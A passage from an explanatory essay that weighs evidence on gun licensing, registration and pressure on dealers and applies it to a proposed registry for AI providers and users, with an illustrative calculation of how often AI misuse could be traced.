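| Both licensing and registration | 5 | 33.7% |
| One of the two | 7 | 72.7% |
| Neither | 13 | 84.2% |

Other characteristics of the cities explained little of the large gap between the top and bottom groups. Criminals in states with both laws seem to have had trouble getting guns from local dealers. Cities with more people living just across the border in a state without these laws had a smaller share of local guns, which suggests traffickers were bringing guns in from there.

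But a smaller share of crime guns coming from local dealers may not mean fewer crime guns. Imagine a city without either law where police recover 1,000 crime guns, 842 from local dealers and 158 from other states. If the laws cut off most of the local supply and nothing replaced it, police would recover about 80 local guns, or 33.7% of a new total of about 238. If traffickers instead replaced every missing gun with one from another state, police would still recover 1,000, including 337 local guns. The local share, which the study measured, would be the same in both cases, though crime might be very different.

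The study also can't show the effect of registration alone. To find that out, researchers would compare states that have only licensing with states that have both. Webster and colleagues had just seven cities with one of the two laws, and they grouped the cities that had licensing with those that had registration.

Few comparisons separate the effects of gun licensing and registration because legislatures tend to adopt the two together. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that 50 states provide very little data for this kind of question, especially when the outcome is as rare as a mass shooting. According to The Community Guide's *Violence*, researchers have even disagreed about which states have which laws. Public Health Law Research notes that a well-known 2005 review found only five studies of licensing, registration or both.

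Licensing and registration may also depend on each other. If a court takes away someone's licence after a conviction for domestic violence, police can use a register to see how many guns to collect. Without licensing, the same register might list the guns of a person nobody had checked. Adding up separate effects for each policy could therefore miss much of the benefit of having both.

RAND, a research organisation that has reviewed studies of American gun laws for a decade, is more positive about licensing than about registration. In its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), the evidence on recording sales and registering guns was "inconclusive". In its final scheduled review, published in January and covering 207 studies, RAND (2026) was more confident than before that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides. According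 to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), RAND still rates that evidence as "limited", which is well below its top rating.

County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* calls the evidence for licensing "strong", so reviewers differ in how much proof they require. But even the stronger rating is for a policy that stops some people from buying guns, so it isn't evidence on whether a list of guns would reduce crime by itself.

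### Why machine guns are a poor test

People very rarely commit crimes with registered machine guns, as supporters of registration sometimes point out, but registration may not be the only reason. Private buyers must also submit fingerprints and wait for federal approval, and Congress closed the register to new guns for private owners in 1986. Because the supply is fixed, a registered machine gun now usually costs well over $10,000.

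Few robbers would pay that much when a small illegal device can make an ordinary pistol fire automatically. The register, the approval process, the price or all three could explain why registered machine guns are rarely used in crime.

In October 2026, the government decided to stop enforcing registration for silencers and short-barrelled guns. This might eventually allow a better test of registration's effect on crime, because people who buy from dealers must still pass a background check. But the $200 tax on these items ended at the start of the same year, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two changes.

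### Registers in Australia and New Zealand

Australia's gun reforms can't show the effect of registration alone because they introduced several measures at once. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia's governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, bought back about 650,000 guns, tightened licensing and required owners to register every gun. Langmann counted eight studies of these reforms, seven of which found no link to gun homicides. Some studies found that gun suicides fell, but suicides by other methods were falling too.

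Each Australian state and territory has kept its own gun register. In December 2023 their leaders agreed to build a national one, which they expected to finish in 2028. They promised to speed up the work after two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025. Police said one attacker had a gun licence and six registered guns. A better register might help officials notice that a licence holder has become dangerous, but someone who expects to die in an attack has no reason to care whether police can trace the gun.

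New Zealand may eventually provide better evidence. It had licensed gun owners for four decades without registering most rifles and shotguns. In June 2023 it opened a full register and gave owners until 2028 to register their guns, so researchers will be able to see what registration adds to an existing licensing system. The register opened four years after a ban on most semi-automatic guns, which will make it harder to separate the effects of the two.

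So far the evidence from New Zealand's gun register is about compliance. By 2025, owners had registered several hundred thousand guns, out of perhaps 1.2 to 1.5 million in the country. In November 2025 the government decided to keep the register in its planned rewrite of the gun laws, over the objections of ACT, one of the governing parties. With so many guns still unregistered, it is too early to look for an effect on crime.

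### Gun dealers under pressure

The evidence is more encouraging for measures aimed at sellers. In 1999, trace data showed that Badger Guns & Ammo, a shop near Milwaukee, was the country's leading seller of crime guns. After the bad publicity, it stopped selling small, cheap handguns. Daniel Webster, who also led the 25-city study, and his colleagues measured what happened to "new" crime guns, those police recovered within a year of sale. They later used similar methods to study the Tiahrt limits on trace data, as well as police stings and lawsuits against dealers elsewhere.

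| What changed | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Badger stopped selling small, cheap handguns in 1999 | Milwaukee | 44% fewer new crime guns in the whole city |
| Congress restricted access to trace data in 2003 | Milwaukee | New crime guns from Badger roughly tripled |
| Undercover stings and lawsuits from 1998 | Chicago | 46% fewer new crime guns |
| Undercover stings and lawsuits in 1999 | Detroit | A gradual fall |
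| Undercover stings and lawsuits in 1999 | Gary, Indiana | No clear change |
| New York City sued dealers in other states from 2006 | Ten of those dealers | Their guns were about 84% less likely to turn up in New York crimes |

Milwaukee's result is striking because criminals could have gone to another shop. If they had all done so, fewer new crime guns would have come from Badger, but the number across the city would have stayed the same. Some buyers may have switched to older guns, which that number leaves out, so we can't assume that shootings fell by close to 44%.

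The results after 2003 fit the idea that publicity had been restraining the shop. But the Tiahrt amendments also changed the rules on background-check records and stock checks, which may have contributed to the results, and the shop's managers could have changed their habits for unrelated reasons. Much of this research comes from the same small group, so it would be good to see others repeat it.

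Still, the studies' results point in the same direction, and the mechanism makes sense. A dealer has a known address, a licence to lose and money that a court can take, so a lawsuit threatens a dealer more than it does most people who commit gun crimes. In 2015 a Milwaukee jury ordered the gun shop Badger Guns to pay nearly $6 million to two police officers. A teenager had shot them with a pistol that a straw purchaser bought for him at the shop.

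Trace records were necessary for much of this pressure, but they weren't enough. Although ATF already had records of Badger's sales, the shop changed its policy only after the public learned about them. New York used trace data to help choose which dealers to sue, then sent investigators to pose as straw purchasers. A secret register that nobody uses to inspect, sue or embarrass careless sellers probably won't have the same effect.

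### Who would fear an AI register?

The case that a register would deter offenders themselves rests on Daniel Nagin's conclusion that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. In his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), he stressed that the evidence is mainly about the chance of being caught, and much less about the chance of being convicted or imprisoned afterwards.

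He also distinguished between police preventing a crime by being present, as when they patrol a street with many robberies, and police catching the offender later. The evidence of deterrence is much better for police presence. A register helps only with catching people afterwards, so this research supports it less than one might expect.

Offenders may also not notice small improvements in tracing. Suppose a register raises a fraudster's chance of arrest from 2% to 3% per fraud. That is a 50% increase, but the share of fraudsters who commit ten frauds without being arrested falls only from 82% to 74%. Most would still conclude from experience that they were safe.

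Careless operators are probably the easiest to influence. A company whose agent floods another firm's servers didn't set out to commit a crime and usually has no plan to avoid being identified. If the company expects the victim to find it and send a bill, it has good reason to set spending limits and watch what its agents do. Even a modest penalty could work, because these precautions are often cheap.

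An opportunistic criminal might use a personal account to run a small scam or make sexual images of a classmate, perhaps without realising that the provider keeps logs. An identity check could deter some of these people by reminding them that the company knows who they are, even if nobody ever searched the records. Others would look for a model to run privately, and the easier that was, the more would succeed.

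For organised groups abroad, identification may not lead to an arrest. Of the Storm-2139 developers Microsoft named, police can reach the one in Britain much more easily than the one in Iran. Tracing can still help investigators shut down accounts, seize websites and warn other companies, which makes the group's work more expensive even if its members don't fear prison.

States have the least to fear from being traced, because their hackers are following orders and their governments are unlikely to hand them over. The FBI blamed North Korea for the October 2026 theft from Binance without any register of agents, and North Korea had already been under heavy sanctions for years. A provider's logs could strengthen the evidence for such an accusation, but a government that expects to be accused anyway may not mind much.

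### An illustrative calculation for AI

How often could investigators trace AI misuse to the person responsible? Suppose that 70% of misuse happens on hosted models. Providers manage to match 80% of those cases to a session in their logs, and half of the matched accounts lead to the real user. Then:

share attributed = 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28%

If offenders moved to private machines until only 30% of misuse was on hosted models, the share of misuse traced would fall to 12%, even if providers were as good at tracing as before. These inputs are invented, but changing them shows which problems matter most.

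| Scenario | Misuse on hosted models | Sessions matched | Accounts that lead to the user | Misuse attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 80% | 50% | 28% |
| More offenders use private machines | 30% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Logs survive in only 39% of cases | 70% | 39% | 50% | 14% |
| Stricter identity checks, nobody leaves | 70% | 80% | 70% | 39% |
| Stricter identity checks, some offenders leave | 50% | 80% | 70% | 28% |

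The 39% for surviving logs comes from the earlier example of logs kept for 30 days. It assumes that the provider finds the right session whenever the log still exists.

The last two rows show how switching could cancel out the benefit of identity checks. The checks make accounts much more likely to lead to the user, but if they also reduce the hosted share from 70% to 50%, investigators attribute no more misuse than before. Users of hosted models would then have given up some privacy without any improvement in tracing.

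Nobody knows the true values of these inputs. The share of misuse on hosted models is the hardest to measure. Matching has been tested on artificial conversations, but there is no published trial on a large provider's real logs. For the last input, the closest figure for guns is 19%, the share of cases in which the recorded buyer was also the possessor, among those where police and ATF identified both. The share might be higher for AI accounts, since most people use their own, or lower, since serious offenders can steal or rent one.

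An average could also hide a big difference between offenders. If half of all misuse came from amateurs and half from professionals, and investigators identified 54% of the amateurs but only 2% of the professionals, the average would be 28%. Police would be solving many small cases while rarely identifying the most harmful groups.

The calculation also covers only misuse that victims report. If they reported a quarter of it, 28% of reported cases would be 7% of the total. Investigators could solve some of those cases without a register, through payments, witnesses or ordinary police work. The steps in the calculation require providers to keep logs, search them and know their customers, but they don't require a government list of AI systems. A register would help mainly if the law used it to impose those duties, or if investigators didn't know which company to ask.

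### Would providers behave differently?

The best argument for registering AI providers comes from the studies of gun dealers. If a regulator compared how often people misused each company's service, a reseller with ten times the usual rate of fraud would be under pressure to explain why. It might start checking customers more carefully to avoid bad publicity, lawsuits or an inspection, even if the regulator never identified most of the fraudsters.

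AI providers are in some ways easier to influence than gun dealers. There are far fewer large ones, they care about their reputations, and they can change their rules for every customer in a day. They can also suspend an account after giving a customer access, while a dealer can't take back a pistol after selling it. A provider has a reason to improve its monitoring even if the culprits are abroad and will never face trial.

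Opponents argue that honest people would do most of the paperwork while criminals avoided it. Registering Canadian hunters' rifles was very expensive, and researchers still disagree about whether it saved any lives. An AI registry could similarly collect forms from universities and small companies while offenders used stolen accounts or ran open-weight models at home. The cost of compliance might also put small providers out of business, while large ones could absorb it.

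This objection is strongest against registers of users or of every published model. It is weaker against duties on companies that sell access, because those companies can't avoid the register as easily as their customers can. But customers could still avoid strict rules in one country by using a provider in another, just as gun traffickers could avoid one state's strict laws by buying across the border.

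A badly designed registry could make providers less careful. If a regulator counted only the misuse that AI companies reported themselves, the company with the best monitoring would look the worst, and its rivals would learn to stop looking for misuse. Gun dealers can't lower their trace counts this way, because traces start with guns that police recover. The regulator would need to start from victims' complaints and ask every provider to search its logs for the same incidents. It would also have to penalise companies that kept no logs, or deleting the evidence would become the easiest way to get a clean record.
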